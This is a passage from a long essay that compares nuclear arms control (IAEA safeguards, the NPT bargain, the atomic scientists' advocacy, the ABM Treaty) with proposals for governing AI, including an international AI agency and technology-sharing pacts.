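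### The IAEA's two tasks

The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953. Eisenhower wanted to spread atomic materials and expertise among states in return for their promise not to seek the bomb, whereas the Baruch Plan would have concentrated both in one international body. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) describes the euphoria that followed the speech. In 1955 a UN conference on peaceful atomic energy drew some 1,500 delegates from 38 countries, more than any earlier scientific meeting.

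The agency's statute requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to make sure that this work does not serve any military purpose. Electricity never became "too cheap to meter", and the agency has achieved more in medicine and farming than in power generation. Its recent work includes delivering mammography units to Latin America, according to the IAEA (2025).

The second task falls to a small organisation. Chesterman puts the agency's staff at about 2,500 and its budget at $700 million, and notes that it is less than a quarter the size of Tokyo's fire department. The agency cannot punish anyone. Its Board of Governors, made up of some member states, meets five times a year and judges whether states are complying. The Board can report a state to the UN Security Council, where each of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises has a veto.

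### Safeguards step by step

Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In the 1950s they covered only material and technology that states received through particular supply deals. Since the NPT came into force in 1970, as a tutorial by NTI, an American non-proliferation group, explains, every member without nuclear weapons has had to accept comprehensive safeguards. IAEA training slides set out the procedure for each plant, which goes roughly as follows:

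1. The state declares its nuclear material and fills in a questionnaire about the plant's design. Inspectors visit to see whether the plant matches.
2. The agency works out how an operator could remove material unnoticed.
3. It divides the plant into accounting areas and chooses the points at which to measure material.
4. Inspectors compare the plant's books with the state's reports, then count, weigh and sample the material itself.
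5. They install seals, cameras and detectors to cover the time between visits, and make some visits unannounced.
6. They may also take environmental samples, because traces of plutonium or highly enriched uranium can reveal work that the state did not declare.

The fourth step is the core of the system, and the IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* compares it to a bank audit. Speed matters as well as accuracy, so the agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb, within a month (IAEA, 2025).

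Nuclear material accounts never balance perfectly. Nuclear Engineering International puts the uncertainty at 1–10% for radiation measurements and 0.1–1% for laboratory analysis, which destroys a small sample. At a plant that handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a consistent error of 1% could hide the loss of 10 kilograms, more than the significant quantity of 8 kilograms, while an error of 0.1% could hide the loss of only one. Inspectors at large plants therefore need seals and cameras as well as accounts.

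The IAEA made more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024 (IAEA, 2025). It draws conclusions about states each year, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that it did so for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024. For 75 of them, it ruled out secret nuclear work and concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could confirm peaceful use only for the material they had declared. The stronger conclusion requires a state to accept an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access.

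### The bargain of 1968

The NPT began as a deal between the superpowers. Stafford and Trager recount that by the end of 1966 Washington and Moscow had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many other governments objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. According to a 1958 American estimate, several of these objectors could have built a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers had to offer them something.

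The final treaty contains three promises to the states without nuclear weapons. Under Article III, inspections must not hamper their economic development. Article IV commits every member to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI requires the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They have kept this promise least well, and the IAEA's official history calls the agency "essentially irrelevant" to the Cold War arms race.

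Some historians doubt that states joined the treaty in exchange for civilian nuclear help. Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that gave up the bomb, and was willing to share technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential to persuading states without nuclear weapons to join. The two views are compatible, since Swango is describing what the United States intended, while Stafford and Trager are describing what other governments demanded.

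### Forty capable states and nine arsenals

About forty states have the industry and science to build nuclear weapons, but only nine possess them. Five of the nine are recognised by the treaty as nuclear-weapon states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined and left. The treaty, alliances and the norm against acquiring the bomb have all helped keep the number this low.

Critics say the regime has contributed to the proliferation it was meant to prevent. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* mentions critics who think civilian nuclear assistance has led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built. Several statistical studies have found that states that receive such assistance are more likely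 to seek nuclear weapons and to acquire them.

These studies do not settle the matter, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor. One of them, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that joining the NPT makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme. After the Indian test, most suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, which gave states that wanted help a reason to accept inspection. The type of help also matters, since a government learns almost nothing about bombs from a cancer clinic but gets most of what it needs from a plant that separates plutonium.

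States have also evaded the rules. Iraq was a member of the NPT and let inspectors into its declared sites while it ran a secret weapons programme. The inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. North Korea did not give a timely and accurate account of its nuclear material. South Africa, which stayed outside the treaty until 1991, later announced that it had secretly built bombs and dismantled them. According to NTI, the IAEA's Board has reported Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria to the Security Council. The additional protocol was the agency's main response to the failures of the early 1990s.

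A state can also legally withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It can therefore accept years of help with civilian nuclear technology, learn from it and then leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Iran has remained a member, but inspectors have lost track of the uranium they had counted for years. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station by the end of August but could not inspect the bombed sites, according to the IAEA (2026). In January 2026 the agency told Iran that without declarations and access it could not rule out the diversion of declared material. Iran replied that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable", according to a later IAEA report (2026). All Israel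 News' *IAEA has not inspected Iran’s nuclear facilities since Iran war began* relays an Associated Press report that the agency lacked up-to-date information on Iran's enriched uranium. By June, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were proposing a resolution on how Iran should return to compliance, according to a UK government statement (2026).

### A model of technology sharing

Stafford and Trager built a model to study an NPT-like bargain over AI. In it, two states, a leader and a laggard, can each fund research in every period. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Every discovery brings immediate benefits, and a state benefits more if its rival lacks the discovery. At some point that neither state can predict, a discovery will turn out to be "transformative" AI. The first state to reach it wins a prize in every later period,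 and the other suffers a loss.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both return to competing permanently. The leader can be sure of finishing first, while the laggard gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments, and it shares only what it has already tested.

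Whether both sides will accept the pact depends on the gap between them. This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than the model. Finishing first is worth 100 points. Under the pact, the leader would share discoveries worth 30 points to the laggard and lose 25 points of advantage by doing so. If the two race instead, the leader loses 15 points from the laggard's accidents. The laggard's own research brings it a net gain of 5 points, apart from its chance of finishing first.

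| Leader's lead, in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's points: race / pact | Leader's points: race / pact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45 / 30 | 45 / 75 | The laggard refuses and they race |
| 2 | 20% | 25 / 30 | 65 / 75 | Both accept the pact |
| 3 | 5% | 10 / 30 | 80 / 75 | The leader refuses and they race |

A laggard that is close behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up. One that is far behind would gladly accept a pact, but it poses too little threat for the leader to make concessions. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In one of their numerical examples, the pact works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead.

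The effect depends on how much the ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without any deal. If they are worth a lot, the two sides race however large the gap is. If their value is in between and accidents are harmful enough, the leader may share even with a distant laggard just to stop it from experimenting.

Higher stakes can make a pact easier to reach because the leader has more to lose in a race. If first place were worth only 20 points in the example, the leader would lose at most 23 points by racing, through accidents and lost chances of winning, but 25 by sharing. It would therefore refuse the pact whatever the size of its lead.

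Cash can fail where sharing works, because cash does not stop the gap from growing. Suppose the leader is two discoveries ahead and offers the laggard 30 points in ten yearly instalments of 3. After a year the leader is three discoveries ahead and would now rather race than keep paying. A laggard that foresees this expects 13 points from waiting (3 from the first instalment and 10 from racing late) and 25 from racing now, so it races now. Paying the whole sum at once is no better, since the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Cash still works in some versions of the model, particularly when discoveries are rare and the gap grows slowly.

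The pact can also survive poor monitoring. In one version of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, though an accident would reveal it. The laggard sometimes gains by cheating, and in those cases the leader never agrees to share. But secret research isn't worthwhile if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely or damaging. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. The leader then has to share something on a fixed schedule, and the pact may collapse through bad luck, because the laggard cannot tell a leader with nothing new to share from one that is cheating. Stafford and Trager tested these two problems separately, whereas real rivals would face both at once.

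They find the Goldilocks effect in the history of the NPT. The nuclear powers made concessions because several states were close to building a bomb, and most other states accepted the treaty because they were not too close. India fits this explanation well, since it was close and refused to sign. West Germany and Japan fit less well, because they were also close but joined, and both had American protection. A state's distance from a bomb also doesn't explain why the nuclear powers promised help to dozens of states that had no prospect of building one.

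The model also differs from the NPT in what the leader shares. A nuclear power shares reactors and medical isotopes but keeps its bomb designs secret. In the model, all knowledge lies on a single path to transformative AI, and the leader shares the steps it took earlier. The equivalent for AI would be to hand over last year's system. Chinese companies already give anyone who wants them AI systems only some months behind the best, so a laggard would need a better offer before it promised to stop its own research. The United States and China may also be too close in AI capability for the pact to work, in which case China would be the state to refuse. Stafford and Trager draw no firm policy conclusions from the model, which is most useful for explaining why a promise of continuing access may be more credible than a promise of money.

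### Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency

Chesterman considered models other than the IAEA for a global AI body, such as the organisation that manages internet domain names and the climate panel that advises governments. He thought the body would have to do more than coordinate and advise, because some uses of AI should be forbidden everywhere. His hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency (IAIA) borrows three things from the IAEA.

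Under the proposed bargain, states that lead in AI would accept limits because they know their lead will not last, and other states would get help in using AI for development. Chesterman likens "AI for Good", the name of a series of UN conferences that began in 2017, to "Atoms for Peace".

The second is a short list of prohibitions. States would ban autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and AI that might be impossible to control or contain. They would also have to stop anyone from deploying a system that investigators could not trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. The agency would set safety standards, collect information about rogue systems and receive warnings of emergencies. Chesterman did not expect states to volunteer such warnings. The Soviet Union was slow to admit the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and states did not adopt a treaty obliging them to report nuclear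 accidents until afterwards.

Chesterman wanted to copy the IAEA's structure, in which a small board runs the agency between annual meetings of all the members. Companies, academics and campaigners would have a role, but national governments would do most of the enforcing.

In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, published a year later, Trager doubted that the most powerful states would give up autonomous weapons, and suggested letting a few of them keep the weapons, as the NPT does with nuclear weapons. Those few would then have a reason to stop the weapons from spreading, and would guarantee the security of states that did without. Chesterman, by contrast, thought a ban was attainable if it bound everyone equally. The long and nearly fruitless UN talks on these weapons support Trager's doubts, but they do not show that other states would accept the two-tier alternative.

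Chesterman acknowledged weaknesses in the analogy. Nuclear energy involves specific processes and materials, while "AI" is a vague term for something with very wide uses. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and he expected AI weapons to be neither. He also said little in his proposal about what inspectors would count. He considered a register of AI systems but thought it unworkable on a large scale, since it might have to include every computer program.

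Belfield later proposed using compute to fill this gap. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", a state could import advanced AI chips only if an international AI agency had certified its regulation of the largest models. The agency could then count chips, and member states could withhold them from states that broke the rules. But the threat of losing access would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and it will have less effect on China as China learns to make its own.

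### Separating civilian from military uses

Inspectors can tell power station fuel from bomb material by measuring the share of uranium-235. No similar measure separates civilian from military AI, because the same model can summarise both medical records and intelligence reports.

But the measure applies to the fuel, not the plants. Enrichment plants can serve peaceful or military purposes, and plants that reprocess reactor waste produce plutonium. An American intelligence estimate of 1963 described the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". The NPT has worked without a clean separation between peaceful and military technology, so agreement does not require one.

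Inspection under the treaty worked partly because nuclear technology is isolated. A visitor to a reactor learns very little about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal the secrets of their civilian nuclear industry, but they raised no wider fears about military security. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow check that they were not building a bomb. Inspection had failed in 1946 because the Soviet Union feared it would give American bombers a list of targets. That problem was much smaller for a state whose nuclear plants stood apart from the rest of its defences.

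An agreement therefore depends on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and on how much else an inspection would reveal.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian uses? | Would inspection reveal much else? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warships, 1922 | Yes, by their guns and armour | Yes, about other ships and shipyards | Limits without inspectors |
| Long-range missiles, early 1970s | Yes, once they were in silos | Little | Limits without inspectors |
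| Nuclear material | Only with close inspection | Little | Intrusive inspections |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1978–89 | No | Yes, about military and commercial satellites | No agreement |

AI seems most similar to the case in the last row. In the anti-satellite talks, Soviet negotiators kept asking for limits on the American space shuttle, since a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian, but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. An inspector checking whether an AI model had a military purpose might similarly need to see its code, its training data and its users' work, and could learn the secrets of hospitals, banks and armies by doing so.

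A technology can become easier or harder to regulate over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because their military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s the two had diverged, and the superpowers agreed on the first missile limits. Satellites became harder to regulate as more industries and armed forces used them. AI is moving in the same direction, which is an argument for starting to regulate it early.

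Governments could also isolate the training of the largest models by requiring companies to do it in dedicated data centres that served no customers and held no military data. Inspections there would then reveal much less about everything else. They would still reveal how the models were made, and companies could no longer use the same chips for training and for serving customers. Inspectors could check how developers built the models, but would have no control over what armies later did with them.

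Even then, the inspectors would need to know what they were trying to prevent. An essay in AI Frontiers argues that a state either has the bomb or does not, and that even a crude one transforms its position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. The IAEA can define failure as the loss of enough material for one bomb. An AI agency would have to choose a level of capability that counted as failure, and rival governments would each want that threshold set where it hurt the other more. The essay favors building on bodies that set common standards, such as those for aviation and telecommunications. These suit most of AI well, but they were not designed to stop a government from building something it badly wants.

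### "An IAEA for AI", 2023–2026

The idea reached a wide audience in spring 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported it. Afina and Lewis (2023) quickly objected in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that comparing AI with nuclear weapons was distorting the debate on regulation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that several overlapping institutions would emerge instead of a single agency.

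By 2026 some of the idea's best-known supporters were asking for less. In July Altman proposed a forum led by the United States and, as Chesterman and Hall (2026) pointed out in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, did not mention the UN. Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall still wanted an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, but a milder one than Chesterman had described in 2021. It would gather evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments learn to regulate, but it would not license every model. They wrote as the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where a new scientific panel was due to present its preliminary report.

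Chesterman and Hall would let a coalition of willing states begin without waiting for the United States and China. The IAEA also started modestly, and had existed for thirteen years before the NPT made it responsible for inspecting most of the world. But the United States and the Soviet Union belonged to it from the beginning, and could offer reactors and fuel to states that accepted inspection. A coalition without the United States and China would have few of the strongest models to inspect, and little to offer governments that could already download Chinese models.

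## Scientists as advocates of arms control

The people who called for an "IAEA for AI" had no power to create one. The atomic scientists of the 1940s likewise could only recommend international control of the bomb. AI governance researchers have drawn conflicting advice from the experience of those scientists and of the arms control experts who came after them.

### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

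Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and learned in England how far the Allied bomb project had got. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to discuss atomic energy with Stalin while the three were still allies. Robert Oppenheimer, who knew Bohr at Los Alamos, described the attempt in lectures that The New York Review of Books published in shortened form. Bohr first won over Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, and Felix Frankfurter, a justice of the US Supreme Court. Early in 1944 Frankfurter took the idea to Roosevelt, who gave Bohr an encouraging message to take back to London.

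Churchill met Bohr that May. Nobody had prepared Churchill for the meeting, and he bickered with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, while Bohr could hardly speak. (Cherwell, then Frederick Lindemann, was the man Szilard had approached about secrecy in 1935.) In August Bohr had a long talk with Roosevelt and left very hopeful.

A month later Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a secret note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home. In the note, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they rejected telling the world about the bomb with a view to an international agreement, and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Bohr had suggested only a private approach to Stalin, not a public announcement. He had also politely declined a written invitation to Russia from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza. That contact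 probably prompted Churchill's remark, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Hardly anyone knew about the note. According to the editors' notes to Churchill's letter *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy after Roosevelt died, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph of theirs.

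Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, who then sent him to Churchill. Roosevelt did encourage Bohr first, but he met him only after Churchill had, and he was probably never convinced, since he signed the opposite policy within weeks of their meeting. Ord also argues that the plan carried little risk because Soviet spies already had the secrets. He is right about the risk, but Stalin wanted his own bomb, and a frank conversation in 1944 might have changed Stalin's view of his allies without changing his desire for a bomb.

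### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

In March 1945 Leo Szilard, then at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt on what the bomb would mean after the war. Einstein wrote to the president to get him an appointment, saying "I have much confidence in Szilard's judgement" (quoted in CERN Courier), but Roosevelt died before they could meet. Szilard then got a White House appointment through acquaintances of Truman in Kansas City, and Truman referred him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) quotes Byrnes as saying that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in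 policymaking "made an unfavorable impression on me".

On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson and Truman on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Seven Chicago scientists, including Szilard, answered ten days later with *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). Eugene Rabinowitch was its main author, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The scientists predicted that other countries might have bombs within ten years and that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first and then seek international control. To officials who thought a race was unavoidable, they argued that the later it began, the larger the American head start would be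 (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

The Interim Committee's own scientific panel, made up of Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, replied that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war, and on 21 June the committee agreed. The Carnegie Endowment finds that neither group seriously considered what the Chicago scientists had said about international control. This is a little harsh on the panel, because Atomic Archive's *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) recommends telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and asking how they could all cooperate. By Oppenheimer's account, the committee accepted the idea and planned to raise the subject at the Potsdam conference in July. At the conference, Truman casually mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon, and Stalin wished him luck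 with it.

Szilard's last attempt was a petition to Truman on 17 July, which 69 colleagues also signed. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the full terms of surrender and refused them, and to consider the danger of an arms race. The petition probably never reached him. Ord thinks its main effect was to encourage General Groves to act against Szilard and dismiss many of the signatories.

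### The scientists' movement

After the bombing of Hiroshima revealed the bomb to the public, the scientists could campaign openly. Between October and December 1945, about thirty of them went to Washington, lobbied Congress, gave interviews and spoke on the radio. They founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They wanted civilians instead of the army to control atomic energy at home, and an international body to control it abroad.

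The scientists got most of what they wanted from domestic law in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and according to Palladium an angry Groves suspected that Szilard had written it. But many of them disliked its secrecy rules. Their ideas on international control reached the State Department through Oppenheimer, who drafted much of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. None of the other consultants knew enough about atomic energy to write it without him. The movement then lost control of the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the Canadian spy scandal and Baruch's appointment caught the scientists unprepared, because Truman and the few people around him made the decisions.

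Officials often thought the scientists naive. The diplomat George Kennan wrote that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens", and Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist". As the Cold War set in, officials also began to see them as a security risk. In 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard under a law against private negotiation with foreign governments, because he had written an open letter to Stalin. The FBI eventually collected more than 1,500 pages on Einstein.

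### The arms controllers and the ABM Treaty

Around 1960 another group of American physicists, economists and strategists, many of them at Harvard, MIT and RAND, took up the problem with a smaller aim. They asked how two hostile states with nuclear weapons could make war less likely, and most did not expect to abolish the bomb. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out this approach in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*.

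Among other things, the group concluded that missile defences could be dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other side's. A defence that can stop 100 missiles would do little against an attack by 1,000, but it would protect the attacker from the 100 that the victim has left to strike back with. Such a defence therefore gives an advantage to whoever attacks first, and the other side will build more missiles to overcome it. Most people found this hard to accept, because a defence seems harmless.

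Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits this American epistemic community with a key role in creating the superpowers' shared understanding of arms control. He argues that leaders relied on the experts' theories and models because nobody had fought a nuclear war. Some of the experts also held office, including Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. Others met Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, which Szilard had helped to found and which began in 1957.

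Soviet leaders took years to accept limits on missile defences. At a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that such defences would speed up the arms race, but Kosygin angrily rejected the idea. In 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each side to two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each.

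The experts' theory of stability was only one of the reasons for the treaty, though it is hard to see how anyone would have thought of limiting defences without it. Soviet leaders were readier to bargain once they had roughly caught up in missiles. Defences were expensive and worked badly, and in 1969 the American programme survived in the Senate by a single vote, after many scientists had spoken against it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds a political explanation, which is that the treaty served three purposes at once, so people could support it whether they wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage over the other side.

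The treaty lasted about thirty years, and the physicist Zia Mian remarks that other arms control agreements also seem to collapse after about that long. Experts had got their idea into a treaty, but a later government with different advisers could still abandon it.

### Four readings of the record

Maas drew on Adler's work for the second of his lessons for military AI, that organised communities of experts can catalyse arms control. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis reached a much bleaker conclusion in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, a 2022 study for the consultancy Bismarck Analysis. *Linkpost* (Langosco, 2022), a review of the study for people worried about AI, quotes its thesis that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker". Bohr and Szilard failed despite their fame, good arguments and meetings with powerful people.

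Lerangis's article in Palladium contrasts Szilard with Vannevar Bush. In 1940 Bush first sought support from the army, Congress and Roosevelt's closest aide, and then needed less than ten minutes to get the president's approval for a new research agency. Szilard could get colleagues to sign petitions but had no organisation behind him. Once Bush was in charge, he told Lawrence to go through official channels or stay "utterly on the outside".

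Bush is also the best evidence against the thesis. He sat on Roosevelt's small committee for atomic policy, and he and James Conant wanted international control as much as Bohr did. By September 1945, Stimson, who ran the War Department, did too. They had the positions that Szilard lacked but did not get an agreement either, and no American could have decided for Stalin. Access to power also did not make the scientists agree with one another, since the four on the Interim Committee's panel had it and advised using the bomb.

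A reader of Langosco's review offered a simpler explanation, that Bohr and Szilard failed because the task was very hard. The reader pointed to experts who succeeded without much political power, including the biologists who agreed on limits to genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975 and the scientists behind the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. The reader thought governments' interests in those cases were closer to the experts' advice. Langosco largely accepted this. However, Asilomar fits Burja and Lerangis's argument better than the reader allowed, because the biologists were restricting experiments they ran themselves.

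Zaidi and Dafoe take a middle position. They find that experts have real power to shape proposals, but that this power depends on their political skill. They suggest that experts may do more good by shaping political debate than by doing a little more research. Political skill would have helped Szilard with Byrnes, but it would have done less for the Baruch Plan, whose failure Zaidi and Dafoe attribute to many causes.

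Ord stresses the role of individuals and lists sixteen who may have changed the course of events, some by a year or more. He admits that such a list favours people whose effects were large and easy to see. Nearly all the scientists on it affected how quickly someone got a bomb. Bohr is the only one listed for a plan to control the bomb, and his plan failed. A single scientist could speed up work on a bomb by finding a better method, whereas control needed the consent of several governments. This may be why Ord, who admires the scientists' foresight, doubts that their efforts did good overall.

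Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. Burja and Lerangis studied the 1940s, and Adler the years that followed.

| Attempt | Access to government | Did the experts agree? | Soviet position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr, 1944 | Met both leaders | Bush and Conant held similar views | Nobody asked | Rejected |
| Franck Report and petition, 1945 | Reached advisers, but probably not Truman | No | Nobody asked | No change |
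| Scientists' movement, 1945–46 | Congress and the State Department | Mostly | Opposed the American plan | Civilian control at home, no agreement abroad |
| Arms controllers, 1960–72 | Held government posts | Mostly | Opposed at first, then willing | ABM Treaty |

The only international success came when experts had posts in government and the Soviet Union also wanted a limit. This supports Burja and Lerangis's view that it helps to be inside government, and Maas's view that it helps to have a shared theory ready when governments want one. Their claims are compatible, since Maas writes that experts *can* bring about arms control and Burja and Lerangis deny that they can do so *reliably*. But one success is thin evidence for a general rule. A community of experts that had prepared nothing while waiting for the Soviet Union to change its mind would have looked as powerless as Szilard.

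### AI experts inside companies

The atomic scientists worked for the government, and many of the later arms controllers had university posts, whereas many leading AI experts work for, and often own shares in, the companies that build the most powerful models. These experts know things about unreleased models that outsiders cannot. But when they warn of danger, people may suspect them of advertising their product or of wanting rules that hurt competitors, though Szilard could not have been suspected of either in 1945.

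Some of these experts also meet Burja and Lerangis's condition. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are researchers who decide what their organisations build. The Palladium article raises the question of whether Szilard, with a bomb project of his own, would have kept control of the technology or "simply lost a bigger fight". Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes it plausible that he would have lost. A company head can hold back the company's own models but not a rival's, and the government may object to the conditions the company sets. Most employees have even less power. Langosco notes that many researchers in leading laboratories take the risk of catastrophe seriously, but that this is not enough if others decide whether to train a seemingly safe model with a hundred times more compute.

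In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) describes the surge of public attention that followed. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. In November the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees of both companies doubted that the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

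The warnings may have had some effect. President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September, according to the Associated Press, but announced a task force on AI in October. In November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. The timing is consistent with a response to public alarm but does not prove it. The director of national intelligence heads the task force, so scientists are again advising from outside the inner circle.

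In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Burja and Lerangis's thesis implies nearly the opposite advice, at least for anyone who might rise to real authority. For everyone else, the nuclear record partly supports Bengio. Joseph Rotblat's lone departure from Los Alamos did not slow the bomb, but he went on to help found Pugwash, and the scientists' movement was most influential once its members could speak freely. However, people who leave AI companies lose access to unreleased models. The arms controllers of the 1960s partly avoided this kind of loss by moving between universities, advisory panels and government. National AI institutes could give former laboratory staff a similar place to work, if companies gave the institutes enough access.

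Commercial rivalry also makes it harder for experts to act together, because they can be accused of illegal collusion, a risk the physicists who agreed to withhold papers in 1940 did not face. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

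AI experts also have no proposal as specific as the ABM Treaty's limit of 100 interceptors at each of two sites. They disagree about how large the danger is, and those who agree on that still disagree about whether to cap training, control chips or require tests. They do, however, have foreign counterparts. Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which resemble the Pugwash conferences. Pugwash met for fifteen years before the treaty, and it was useful mainly because people on each side had already discussed how a limit might work by the time both governments wanted one.

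## What historical cases can prove about AI

The scholars who disagreed about the power of experts had mostly studied different decades. Similar disagreements are common in this literature, because researchers use a few episodes from the 1940s and the Cold War to draw conclusions about AI, which the people involved never imagined. How far the history supports those conclusions depends on the kind of inference researchers make and the cases they pick.

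### Outcomes and mechanisms

Zaidi and Dafoe warn against concluding from the Baruch Plan's failure that similar plans will fail. They treat the period as close to a single observation, because one large shock to the decision-makers could have changed the result.

A single failure is weak evidence about whether such plans can succeed. Suppose someone considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next plan succeeds at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That is a half before any attempt, a third after one failure, and one in twelve after ten failures in a row. The Baruch Plan's failure is even weaker evidence if Stalin would have rejected almost anything. Someone who thinks the plan's design had a 50% chance of being workable, and that Stalin would have sunk a workable plan 95% of the time, should lower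 that 50% only to about 49% after its failure.

Zaidi and Dafoe prefer to study how officials involved in the Baruch Plan responded to information, formed beliefs and planned. The plan's order of steps, for example, would have let the stronger side leave halfway with an advantage. A negotiator can check a draft AI treaty for the same flaw, even if the Baruch Plan was atypical and failed for other reasons.

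A historian who looks for mechanisms in a well-documented episode will find many, but one case can't show how often each operates. The evidence may also come from only one side, since historians have written relatively little about Soviet policy in these years. For example, American war planners' trouble choosing targets shows that inspection would have endangered the Soviet Union, but not that Stalin refused it for this reason. Lessons about American policymaking, such as the harm that secrecy did, are better supported, although Zaidi and Dafoe point out that even these depend on what historians have chosen to explore.

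### Five bomb programmes

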